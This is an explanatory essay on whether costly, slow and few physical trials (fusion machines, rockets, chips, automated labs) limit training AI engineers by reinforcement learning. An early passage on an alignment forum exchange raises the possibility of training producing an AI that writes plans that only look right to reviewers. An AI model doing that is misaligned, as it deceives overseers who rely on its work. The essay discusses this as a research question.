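# Costly, slow and scarce physical experiments as a limit on training AI for engineering

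## The argument that real tests are too few to learn from

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it heavily to improve language models at mathematics and programming, where a computer can score an attempt in seconds. But testing a fusion generator, a rocket engine or a new chip means building one and running it, which can take years and billions of dollars. An AI system that had to learn engineering from such tests might get results too rarely to learn much.

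A version of this worry came up in August 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, in the comments on johnswentworth's post *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*. A commenter called William_S asked why training would produce an AI that designs a working fusion generator rather than one that writes plans that only look right to the people reading them. Ramana Kumar replied that doing something reliably in the world is easy to turn into feedback, since a sensor reading from a simulation or a test run can serve as the score. William_S then said this might mean letting the AI build fusion generators and scoring it by how much power they generate. The exchange did not settle how many generators the AI would need to build.

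### How training by reward works

The system being trained chooses its actions using a learned rule called a policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and an action is the next piece of text. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the reward is its numerical score.

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on producing training problems automatically, describes the usual training loop. The trainer draws a question, and the model writes several candidate answers. A verifier, a program that checks answers, scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like those that scored 1 more likely and answers like those that scored 0 less likely. The loop repeats with the next question.

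The training loop repeats a great many times. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the numbers for one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. Nobody graded the reasoning that led to the answers. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

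The way DeepSeek did the adjustment matters for engineering, so it is worth a little arithmetic. Each answer competes with the other 15 in its group. Its "advantage" is its own reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update pushes the model towards the right ones. Now suppose all 16 are wrong. Every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. (This leaves aside a second reward that DeepSeek gave for putting the answer in the required format.)

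A learner of this kind therefore has to succeed now and then before it can improve. On a question that it gets right 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will contain at least one right answer about 93% of the time. If its chance is one in a thousand, that figure drops to 1.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, says that automatic rewards often carry little noise, but successes may be rare, and the hard part is finding them among all the possible responses. A beginner's chance of designing a working fusion generator is surely closer to one in a thousand.

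Fast checking makes all those rollouts practical. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, defines a verifiable reward as one that a program can check. The alternative is a learned model that approximates the judgement and has to be monitored. Song (2026), in *Engineering as Code*, estimates that checking a piece of software takes milliseconds to minutes, while checking a physical design takes hours to weeks. That time is spent reviewing the design, before anything is built. At one check per second, DeepSeek's 5.3 million checks would take a single computer about two months, and many computers can share the work. At one check per hour, they would take about 600 years.

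### The argument in four lines

From here on, a trial is one physical test that returns a result. It may be the first run of a newly built device or one run of an existing device.

Outcome-based training rewards a system only for how well its final result performs, not for how it reached that result. DeepSeek's training run on mathematics was outcome-based, and so is the idea of scoring an AI by the power its generators produce.

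Process-based supervision rewards individual steps of the work according to a reviewer's judgement of those steps, not their eventual results. Stuhlmüller and Byun drew this contrast in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, a research organisation that favours judging the process. Their engineering example is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no series of earlier, near-identical telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

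With those terms in place, the argument runs:

1. Outcome-based training needs many scored attempts.
2. In engineering, the score that counts comes from a physical trial.
3. Physical trials are costly, slow and few.
4. Therefore outcomes alone cannot train an AI engineer.

The argument is that AI needs many examples to learn from and real tests provide few, but it puts a number on neither. DeepSeek's 5.3 million is what one run used, not a measured minimum, and a different learner with a different task might need far fewer. Most replies to the argument are attempts to lower the number needed or raise the number available until there are enough.

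Premise 3 could be false if automated laboratories and faster construction produce more trials, and premise 1 could be false if a system can learn more from each trial. DeepSeek's verifier returned only a 1 or 0 for each answer. A test of a physical machine also produces a sensor record, and a learner that could use the whole record might need far fewer attempts.

Knowledge from other sources can weaken either of the first two premises. If the model already knows a lot of physics, its first attempts succeed more often, and the arithmetic above shows how much this affects what it can learn from them. That weakens premise 1. If the knowledge takes the form of a simulator, the simulator can score most attempts without a physical trial. That weakens premise 2, but only to the extent that the simulator agrees with reality.

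The remaining reply is that all three premises and the conclusion are true, but the conclusion only rules out learning from test outcomes alone. If outcomes are too scarce, training can use a different signal, such as an expert's opinion of each step. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes doubts that a reviewer could judge one step in designing an aeroplane without understanding most of the project around it.

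Song instead argues that the main obstacle is that engineers store their designs as geometry, which leaves out what the designer meant, rather than the models or the physics. Checking software can detect a pipe passing through a wall, but it can't determine whether the pipe is supposed to be there. If the design is written as text that states the intended relationships, a program can check it as quickly as it checks code. Song's prototype tests a rack of telecoms equipment against 64 rules, including ones for connector compatibility, power budget and load, in under 200 milliseconds.

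This is a serious objection to premise 2 for buildings and equipment racks, where a good design is largely one that obeys known rules. It is much weaker for a fusion generator. A rule checker could catch a magnet that its supports can't carry, but it couldn't determine whether the plasma will stay confined, because nobody has a complete set of rules for that.

Premise 3 isn't equally true of all engineering either. Ought describes outcome data as "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather for long tasks such as policy decisions and multi-decade forecasts. But it counts "developing physical technologies" among the short tasks, where data is easier to gather, and gives new toxic molecules as an example. That may be fair for molecules, which a laboratory can make and test in batches, but it isn't for power plants.

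### A design, a controller, or an engineer

The number of trials an AI system needs depends on what it is supposed to learn, and discussions of "AI for fusion" often treat as one problem tasks that need very different numbers of trials.

A search for one good fusion generator design ends as soon as a design works, so the system never has to repeat its success. *Reactor Design Optimization*, a project on tokamaks (ring-shaped machines that hold hot plasma in place with magnetic fields), treats the problem this way. Its design calculation takes eight inputs, including the plasma temperature, the maximum magnetic field and the thickness of the blanket that surrounds the plasma. The policy picks values, a simulator works out the resulting machine, and the reward combines cost, the breeding of tritium fuel, operating limits and energy gain. Each simulated attempt costs almost nothing. Real trials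 would come only at the end, to check the simulator. A handful might be enough if the simulator was nearly right, but if it was badly wrong, the search will have optimized the wrong machine, and it will take an expensive trial to find that out. The eight values also leave out most of the detail a factory would need to build the machine.

A controller is a policy that operates an existing machine, reading its sensors and adjusting its settings as it runs. Trials are much easier to get for a controller, because each run of an existing fusion machine, known as a shot, counts as one, and the machine normally survives it. Even so, the researchers who trained a controller for the TCV tokamak at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, used no shots for training. Experimenting on a live plasma can be dangerous and destructive, as IEEE Spectrum reported, so the algorithm learned entirely in simulation.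 On the real machine, conventional methods formed the plasma before the controller took over. This approach needed a good enough simulator, which physicists presumably have because they have been running tokamaks for decades.

A system with general engineering skill could take a brief for a kind of fusion generator that nobody has built, work out what to test first, notice when a supplier's figures don't add up, and then move on to a rocket engine. Learning to do this would require a large number of trials from many different projects. DeepSeek's run made 1.6 passes through its training set, which implies roughly 208,000 different questions. That breadth is presumably a large part of why the model improved at competition problems in general and didn't just memorise answers. Nobody has built that many kinds of power plant. A system trained on a thousand shots from one tokamak could become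 superb at running that machine while learning almost nothing about designing the next one.

The scarcity of real tests is a serious argument against training a general engineer on outcomes alone, but a very weak one against training a controller. For a single design, the argument's strength depends almost entirely on the simulator.

### Late answers and unclear answers

An obvious way to build general skill without many physical tests is to train the system on tasks that are easy to check, such as code and mathematics, and hope that what it learns carries over to engineering. Whether it would is partly an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed.

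Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all of the software engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

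The accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describes a kind of drift that is also familiar in engineering projects. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed approach after that. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When reviews turned up problems, they added caveats and carried on. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Still, the agents could do every technical step but couldn't decide well which steps were worth doing.

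Kumar was right that a fusion generator is easy to score, since a meter can show whether it delivers power. The task is therefore not entirely open-ended, but getting that score takes a long time and a lot of money. AI research often has the reverse problem, where an experiment finishes overnight but people disagree about whether it meant anything. An AI trained for engineering would face both problems, because the clear result comes only at the end, after years of choices that no program can grade.

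Kapoor and colleagues also discuss a bottleneck similar to premise 3. People who doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases often point out that the bottleneck in medicine is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but object that the conversation tends to stop there. They would also ask whether drug testing could be faster, what prevents more of it from being done by computer, and how regulators might work differently. The same questions apply to fusion machines and rocket engines, where some of the delay comes from physics and some from money, paperwork or habit.

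## What full-scale engineering tests cost and how long they take

People who complain that real tests are too expensive or too slow usually conflate three limits: how much each trial costs, how long a round takes, and how many trials can run in parallel. A round is a batch of trials that run in parallel and all return their results before anyone chooses the next batch. More money helps a programme that can't afford its next trial, but it may do little for one that is waiting for results.

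A simple bound keeps the limits apart:

N ≤ min(B/c, W·T/τ)

A budget B covers B/c trials at a cost of c each. If each round takes time τ (tau), T/τ rounds fit into the available time T. With W test rigs working in parallel, each round holds W trials, so the schedule allows WT/τ trials. The number of trials the programme gets, N, is the smaller of B/c and WT/τ, ignoring fractions.

A hypothetical fusion programme has $10 billion and 20 years. Each device costs $2 billion and takes five years to build and test, and the programme must finish one before starting the next. It has enough money for five devices but only enough time for four, so it would end with $2 billion unspent. Doubling the budget wouldn't add a device. With a second construction site, the programme would have time for eight devices but, on the original budget, only enough money for five.

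The bound doesn't account for the order of the trials. Building all five devices at once would take only five years, but the designers would have to settle all five designs before seeing any results. If they built four devices one after another, they would have three chances to correct the design. Training by reward depends on such corrections, and DeepSeek could adjust its model after every batch of answers, more than ten thousand times in all.

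### Building a new machine

ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, is one of the slowest engineering trials. The project goes back to a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) puts the start of research in 2034. It moves operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel mixture that most planned power plants would burn, from 2035 to 2039. CHIP's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (December 2026) still gives 2034 and 2039. The first trial with deuterium and tritium would therefore come 54 years after the summit, and ITER still won't generate electricity then.

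The cost is harder to determine. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, told reporters in 2024 that the latest delay would cost an extra €5 billion, but he wouldn't give a total because members contribute many of the parts. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) cites a figure of €22 billion from the trade outlet NucNet. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports that the EU's auditors expect the new plan to add €4.2 billion to the contributions that fund Europe's share. That sum probably overlaps with Barabaschi's €5 billion, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

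Much of ITER's recent delay came from manufacturing faults rather than plasma physics. Chlorine residues from manufacturing helped to crack the cooling pipes on the thermal shields, and engineers had to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Sections of the vacuum vessel also arrived with edges up to two centimetres out of line where welders had to join them. The first of the nine modules that make up the ring took 18 months to assemble. Crews put it in the pit in May 2022 and had to remove it 14 months later, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Record performance brings ITER assembly back on track*.

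The crews have since become much faster. They lowered the seventh module into place on 25 and 26 November 2026, about 5.3 months after its assembly began, according to ITHome's *全球最大“人造太阳”第 7 个真空室模块吊装就位，安装进度超四分之三*. Assembly is now about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule. So τ can shrink a lot when people repeat the same job. A programme that changed the design every time, as a learner exploring designs would want to, would probably lose much of that gain.

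Regulatory review accounts for some of τ. France's nuclear safety authority briefly halted ITER's assembly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding. More recently, it agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which saves time and money, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026).

SPARC is a much smaller tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is assembling in Massachusetts. CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said in July 2026 that it was about 80% complete but gave no new completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. In September the company's chief scientist said that CFS would switch it on in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). The main test will come after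 the first plasma. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, describes a low-power start followed by gradually stronger shots, until the plasma releases more energy than it takes to sustain it.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) has raised $4 billion since 2018, according to Kaufman's *‘It’ll take more’*. That total is not the price of SPARC alone, because it also pays for work on ARC, the power plant that CFS plans to build in Virginia. The budget isn't fixed either. In *How $863M in new funding fast-tracks commercial fusion power*, CFS called its 2025 round the last before SPARC reached net energy. A year later, with SPARC still unfinished, it raised another $1 billion to speed up ARC.

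CFS is also well into designing ARC before SPARC has run, and says it has deliberately avoided working "purely serially". Overlapping work on the two machines fits more devices into the same number of years. But if SPARC behaves unexpectedly, CFS will have to rework a design it has already paid for, or build ARC without applying what it learned.

The assumption of $2 billion and five years per device is fair, or even a little pessimistic, if Pacific Fusion, another private company, keeps to its plan. It broke ground in August 2026 on a $1 billion campus in New Mexico, where it aims to have a machine that releases more energy than it stores by 2030. But SPARC will have taken about nine years from its developer's founding to switch-on, and at that pace only two devices would fit in 20 years. Fusion projects also have a poor record of keeping to schedule. ITER's planned first plasma moved from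 2016 to 2019, then 2020, then 2025, before the 2024 plan dropped it in favour of a later start with a more complete machine.

Across all programmes, Kaufman counts more than 150 tokamaks built since the 1960s, or roughly two or three a year. For the world as a whole, W has been well above one. An AI system could in principle learn a lot about smaller machines from this record, but it contains no evidence about a working power plant. None of the tokamaks produced net energy, and ITER's plasma chamber and magnets together are nearly ten times as large as those of the biggest existing tokamak.

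### Running a machine that already exists

Once a machine has been built, it can run tests often. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak near Oxford, fired its first shot in June 1983 and reached shot 105,842 on its last day of plasma experiments in December 2023, according to UKAEA's *Pioneering JET delivers final plasma* (2023). World Nuclear News' *JET retires* gives the final number as 105,929 because JET fired a few more shots after those experiments ended. That is an average of about 2,600 shots a year, or seven a day, including days when the machine was idle. DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, typically fires every 10 to 15 minutes on an operating day, and its shot numbers have passed 200,000.

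The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is far slower. It fires lasers at a fuel capsule a few millimetres across and is still the only fusion facility to have produced more energy than it delivered to the target. NIF scientist Kelli Humbird says in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* that it can make only "a couple dozen" ignition attempts a year. DIII-D can fire more shots than that in one working day. The shortage is one reason Humbird's team built a model to predict which attempts will succeed.

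| Machine | Timetable | Cost and trials |
|---|---|---|
| ITER | Research from 2034, deuterium–tritium from 2039 | About €22 billion in total, by NucNet's figure; no shots yet |
| SPARC | About 80% complete in July 2026; switch-on planned for 2027 | $4 billion raised by the company for all its work; no shots yet |
| NIF | First net energy in 2022 | About $1 million per test; roughly two dozen ignition attempts a year |
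| DIII-D | Running since the 1980s | A shot every 10 to 15 minutes on an operating day; more than 200,000 numbered shots |
| JET | 1983 to 2023 | 105,842 shots by the last plasma experiments; about seven per calendar day |

The $1 million figure for NIF comes from MeteoWeb's *Raggi gamma ed elettroni da laser* (2026), which attributes it to Fabrizio Consoli, an Italian physicist who led an experiment at NIF. At that price, $10 billion would pay for 10,000 tests, but at 24 attempts a year, only 480 could be done in 20 years. Consoli's experiment wasn't an ignition attempt, and ignition attempts may well cost more. Even at $10 million each, the budget would cover 1,000, about twice as many as the schedule allows.

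If the imaginary fusion programme built only its first device, it would spend five years and $2 billion on construction and have 15 years left to run the machine. If the remaining $8 billion covered the running costs, it could fire about 39,000 shots at JET's average rate, or 360 at NIF's.

Having 39,000 trials instead of four may solve the problem of scarce data for training a controller. It helps much less in training a system to design machines. Between shots, operators can change the current in the magnets or the heating power, but they can't easily change the size of the vessel or swap its magnets for a different kind. All 39,000 shots therefore come from a single design as far as vessel size and magnet type are concerned.

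Many shots also take place under conditions that differ from a power plant's. JET's last deuterium-tritium campaign lasted seven weeks, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and produced a record 69 megajoules from 0.2 milligrams of fuel. Most of JET's other shots used no tritium. They taught physicists a great deal about plasma, but the total of 105,842 shots overstates how often JET tested what a power plant would have to do.

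Repeating an experiment also uses up one of NIF's two dozen attempts a year, which could have tested a new idea. NIF's record shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy. It was the second try at a design that had first released about 5 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF, attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery. An AI trained only on the first result would have underestimated the design.

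### Rockets and chips

SpaceX nearly ran out of money for its first rocket, the Falcon 1, before it ran out of time. The rocket failed on its first three flights, in March 2006, March 2007 and August 2008, and reached orbit on the fourth in September 2008. The last two flights were only eight weeks apart. At that pace, the schedule would have allowed more than a dozen flights between March 2006 and September 2008. But Elon Musk told the International Astronautical Congress in 2017 that the fourth launch had used the last of the money for the rocket, so B/c in the bound was about four. One more failure might have ended the programme, however quickly the company could have built another rocket.

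Chips have the opposite problem. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that a wafer spends about 12 weeks in the factory on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Packaging and testing bring the total to as much as 26 weeks. At the slow end, a team that waits for each result before ordering the next version gets about two rounds a year, before counting redesign time. But one wafer can carry many different designs, so a single round can test dozens of small circuits at once. W is large but τ hardly changes, so an AI system learning to design circuits would get many results in a few large batches. For a large processor on the newest process, money can also be a limit, because the masks that print the pattern cost millions of dollars per design.

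A new fusion device costs far more than a Falcon 1 flight and takes far longer to build than a wafer. Automated laboratories can raise W and cut τ for materials and small parts, but not for tokamaks, which they don't build.

### Trials that damage the machine

The bound assumes that a rig is ready for the next trial as soon as the last one ends, but some trials break the rig. If each trial has a probability p of wrecking it, the rig will last 1/p trials on average. At a 1% risk, that is about 100 trials, whatever the budget, and the rig would almost certainly never get near JET's total.

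Operators therefore put off dangerous trials. JET's team waited until the last day of plasma experiments to deliberately aim electrons at the machine's inner wall and study the damage. By then, damage could no longer disrupt later plasma experiments. The result was useful for ITER, which faces the same hazard, but getting it in 1990 would have meant risking three decades of experiments.

Wear can also rule out some tests while others continue. Debris has been damaging optical equipment at NIF, so the laboratory lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it repairs the affected units. The record shot used 2.08 megajoules, so NIF can't repeat its best result under the lower limit.

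ITER's schedule is similarly cautious. Early runs will use hydrogen or deuterium plasma, with a sacrificial inner wall to protect the vessel. Operators will start using tritium five years after the start, once they have tested the systems meant to limit damage when a plasma collapses. This order is sensible engineering, but it means that an AI learning from the experiments would get the easy results first and have to wait longest for the most important ones.

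In other fields, trials destroy the hardware on purpose. US certification rules for jet engines require a manufacturer to show that an engine can lose a fan blade at full speed, contain the debris and stay on its mountings without catching fire. The standard test releases a blade inside a running engine, which usually ruins the engine and adds its price to the cost of the trial. The manufacturer must also show that the engine can survive losing a turbine blade. The rules let it replace only one of the two blade tests, the one that unbalances the engine less, with an equivalent analysis based on tests of parts or on service experience. That is normally the turbine test, so the fan blade test still requires a real engine. The same rules call for a 150-hour endurance test, which would take about a week of continuous running.

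### Trials that nobody may run

Where the rules forbid a trial, W and N are both zero for that trial, however large the budget. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. The US Department of Energy counts 1,054 American nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, or about 22 full-scale trials a year. Since then the country has maintained its weapons without explosive tests, as a matter of policy.

They now rely on simulation, old test records and experiments that reproduce part of what happens in a weapon. In October 2025, scientists at NIF exposed gram-sized samples of weapons-grade plutonium to the neutrons from a 3.6-megajoule fusion shot, to see how the material would hold up near a nuclear explosion. Some samples came from an old warhead core and others from a newly manufactured one, so the experiment could compare the two materials, but it couldn't test how a complete warhead would behave.

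## How far automation can speed up physical testing

A programme that has money but is short of time can get more trials by finishing each round sooner or by running more trials in parallel. Automated laboratories have done both in chemistry and biology, and one tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. Fusion machines are much harder to speed up because construction takes up so much of the time between one result and the next.

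### Where the time goes

The table divides a hypothetical six-year cycle for a fusion device into seven stages. The durations are illustrative, and a real project would divide its time differently.

| Stage | Years | What AI and robots could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1.8 | Cut it drastically |
| Fabrication | 1.5 | Speed up machining and inspection, but not the supply of rare materials |
| Assembly | 1.2 | Help with welding, lifting and alignment |
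| Safety approval | 0.6 | Prepare the documents, though a regulator still has to decide |
| Waiting for a facility | 0.3 | Schedule shared equipment better |
| The physical run | 0.3 | Very little |
| Measurement | 0.3 | Analyse data at once, though inspecting worn parts takes longer |

Design takes 30% of this cycle. If AI made it instantaneous, the cycle would still take 4.2 years. In general, if a fraction f of a cycle of length τ becomes s times faster, the new length is

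τ × (1 − f + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Making design ten times faster cuts the six-year cycle to about 4.4 years, and making it instantaneous saves only another two months. Over 20 years, either speed-up would let the programme complete four cycles instead of three.

Robots would have to speed up the building work to make a bigger difference. If they also halved fabrication and assembly time, the cycle would drop to 2.85 years and seven would fit into 20 years. This is plausible, since ITER's crews cut the assembly of a module from 18 months to about five, mostly through practice. But the physical run has a minimum length. A 150-hour endurance test takes 150 hours, and a wall material that has to survive five years of neutrons needs close to five years of exposure, unless a more intense source can substitute.

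The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that better design wouldn't shorten the other stages. An AI that could work through thousands of designs might find a machine that is faster to fabricate because it has fewer welds or can be made in ordinary workshops. But the AI would need to know what goes wrong in factories, which people often learn by building. ITER's engineers, for example, found out about the chlorine residues in their cooling pipes after the pipes had cracked.

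The calculation also assumes that one cycle ends before the next begins. A programme with enough money and building sites could start a new six-year device every year. It would get 15 results in 20 years instead of three, but the first six designs would be under way before any result came in. Engineers could still complete only three designs in sequence if they waited for the results of each before starting the next.

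### Laboratories that run themselves

PoLARIS, an automated laboratory at North Carolina State University, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, according to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*. The aim was to make lead-free nanoplatelets, sheet-like crystals billionths of a metre thick, that glow as brightly as possible. Each recipe reacts inside its own tiny droplet as it flows through the apparatus. Instruments measure the product, and the AI adjusts the ingredients, temperature or reaction time for the next round. People still chose the starting materials and set the goal. The team published the work in Nature Communications in May 2026.

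The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI ran a much larger project, in which the language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making protein without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe it in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 specified the contents of plastic plates with 384 small wells, and a program checked that the lab's robots could carry out each design. The robots then filled the wells, incubated the plates and measured how much protein each mixture made. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record.

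The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates in six months. The six main rounds accounted for 29,527 of them, or about 4,900 per round. A round took about a month on average, although the reaction itself normally took only 20 hours. The high throughput therefore came from testing thousands of mixtures in parallel rather than from fast rounds. Some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours because other users were keeping the laboratory busy.

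The project also needed a lot of human work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, and prepared and loaded the reagents. Early on, results from supposedly identical wells varied by more than 40%, so the staff tested the liquids by hand and changed several of them, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. They also improved the cell extract and the DNA between rounds. Some of the later improvement therefore came from the staff's work, but it's hard to say how much, because GPT-5 got internet access and the paper describing the previous record at about the same time.

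AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, automates longer procedures. Its AI agents plan an experiment, write the code for the instruments and adjust the plan as results come in. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that in one demonstration, AutoDNA wrote data into DNA, stored it, read it back and recovered it without errors, using 11,382 equipment operations. These operations were steps in one long experiment, not separate trials, and the experiment counts as a success only if the data comes back intact.

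AutoDNA tracks which instruments are free and ran concurrent procedures 3.2 times faster, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026). Better scheduling presumably accounts for much of the speedup. People still restock the reagents and service the machines.

Automated laboratories need people to keep them running, and their speed yields more usable trials only if their measurements can be trusted. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials from powders, works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop it, and a graduate student may then have to log in from bed to fix it. The lab's staff also had to correct a 2023 paper in Nature that reported dozens of new materials, after outside researchers questioned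 whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

### From droplets to machines

Smith and colleagues believe that their laboratory produced enough data for reinforcement learning. It is a lot of data for a physical experiment, but DeepSeek's training run on mathematics used 5.3 million scored answers. At Ginkgo's rate, testing that many mixtures would take about 74 years, though a learner might need far fewer.

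Faster laboratories could also make up the difference. *HELIOS* (Das, Gautier and Garnett, 2026) proposes a materials laboratory that would run a million experiments a minute. If it ever reaches that rate, it would match DeepSeek's total in under six minutes. Premise 3 of the scarcity argument, that physical trials are costly, slow and few, may then stop being true for small samples.

Large machines are harder to test this way than the reactions in the protein project. Each reaction used 20 microlitres of liquid, less than a drop from a tap. One plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, which made chance variation easy to spot, and changing the design meant dispensing different amounts of the same liquids. Nobody builds four copies of a tokamak to see how much the results vary, and a new design may need new magnets, new tooling and a new building.

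Mistakes also do little damage in experiments this small. GPT-5 once converted nanolitres to microlitres incorrectly, and the robots filled a whole plate with only glucose and ribose. The error wasted one plate out of 480. A similar error in the drawings for a $2 billion device could delay it by years, so engineers check those drawings at length before they build anything. Large projects are slow partly because they need to avoid such failures, and faster robots don't remove that need.

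Results from small samples may not carry over to larger equipment either. In the protein project, changing the container altered the results even though the volume stayed the same. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes that staff handled manually, but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. That was the lowest plate result of the six best mixtures, so a laboratory that had tested only in plates could easily have rejected the mixture. In fusion, a change of size affects how the plasma loses heat and how much force the magnets must bear, so results from a thousand tabletop devices could be even more misleading.

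Alloys are closer to what a machine builder needs. Radical AI, a company in New York, can make and characterise more than 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). But its tensile tests, which pull a sample until it breaks, still need some human help. Its chief executive, Joseph Krause, calls processing and manufacturing the biggest bottleneck in the field, and the company hasn't yet automated either. He hopes it eventually will, so that finding an alloy and testing whether a factory can make it takes a couple of weeks instead of 10 to 15 years. For now, a fusion company could get candidate alloys for its magnet supports much faster than before, but would still wait about as long for the finished supports.

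Automated labs can make and test complete devices if the devices are small enough. Polybot, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, prints thin films, stacks them, adds electrodes and measures the device's electrical performance, according to the laboratory's *Argonne’s self-driving lab accelerates the discovery process for materials with multiple applications*. It goes from recipe to working device with little human help. This is possible because the device is a stack of films that the same equipment can remake with different settings.

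### Building more prototypes

People who think engineering tests are needlessly scarce often cite SpaceX. Between December 2020 and May 2021, the company flew five prototypes of its Starship upper stage, a steel vehicle 50 metres tall, to an altitude of 10 kilometres or more. The first four exploded, one of them a few minutes after landing, and the fifth landed intact. SpaceX kept up this pace of about one flight every five weeks by building several prototypes at once and treating them as expendable. It also scrapped three unfinished ones when a better design was ready.

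SpaceX's programme is good evidence that a large machine doesn't have to be a one-off. The company chose cheap steel, built in the open air and accepted failures that a crewed or nuclear project couldn't. An AI system working in such a programme would get several results a year on complete vehicles, and the sensor records of each failure. The total would still be a few dozen results over many years, compared with tens of thousands from a laboratory that tests droplets.

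Approval can hold up even a company that builds quickly. In early September 2023, Elon Musk announced that the second complete Starship was ready to launch and waiting for a licence. The US Federal Aviation Administration granted one in mid-November, about ten weeks later. At five weeks per prototype, SpaceX could have built two more in that time. Regulators had good reasons to look closely, because the first launch had wrecked the pad and scattered debris.

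Helion, a fusion company in Washington state, has taken this approach with a series of increasingly powerful machines, and began operating its seventh in December 2024. Its engineers learned from each machine before committing to the next, which is not possible in a programme that builds a single giant machine. However, none of the first six produced net electricity, so even a rapid series may not produce the most important result until the end.

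Modular designs could get more trials out of one machine. When researchers at MIT proposed the ARC power plant in 2015, they gave it magnets that come apart so that operators could lift out the inner vessel and try another. A tokamak like that could test several vessel designs without a rebuild of the rest of the machine, which would weaken the objection that all of a machine's shots come from one design. The size of the magnets would still limit what could go inside them, and the joints would add a point of failure. Neutrons would make the used vessel radioactive, so remote-controlled equipment would have to swap it, probably slowly.

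Mass production helps testing most when the product is small. A company that plans to sell thousands of identical reactors could afford to destroy dozens in testing, much as carmakers crash cars. No fusion company can do this, because nobody has a working design to mass-produce.

### More ideas than tests

AI already seems to be speeding up thinking more than testing. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because research tasks would get done faster. But if AI speeds up only the work that comes before a test, the backlog of untested ideas will grow.

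The message counts are only weak evidence that testing is falling behind. People use a chatbot for what a chatbot can do, so the counts would be skewed towards reading and writing even in a field where tests were plentiful. The 98% figure is a forecast, and people who have signed up for an AI service may be more optimistic than their colleagues.

Anthropic's economists analysed 207,000 research sessions for *How scientists use Claude* (2026). They estimate that current AI could roughly double output in computational fields, but laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). *Conjecture Machines* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, likewise treats validating AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders.

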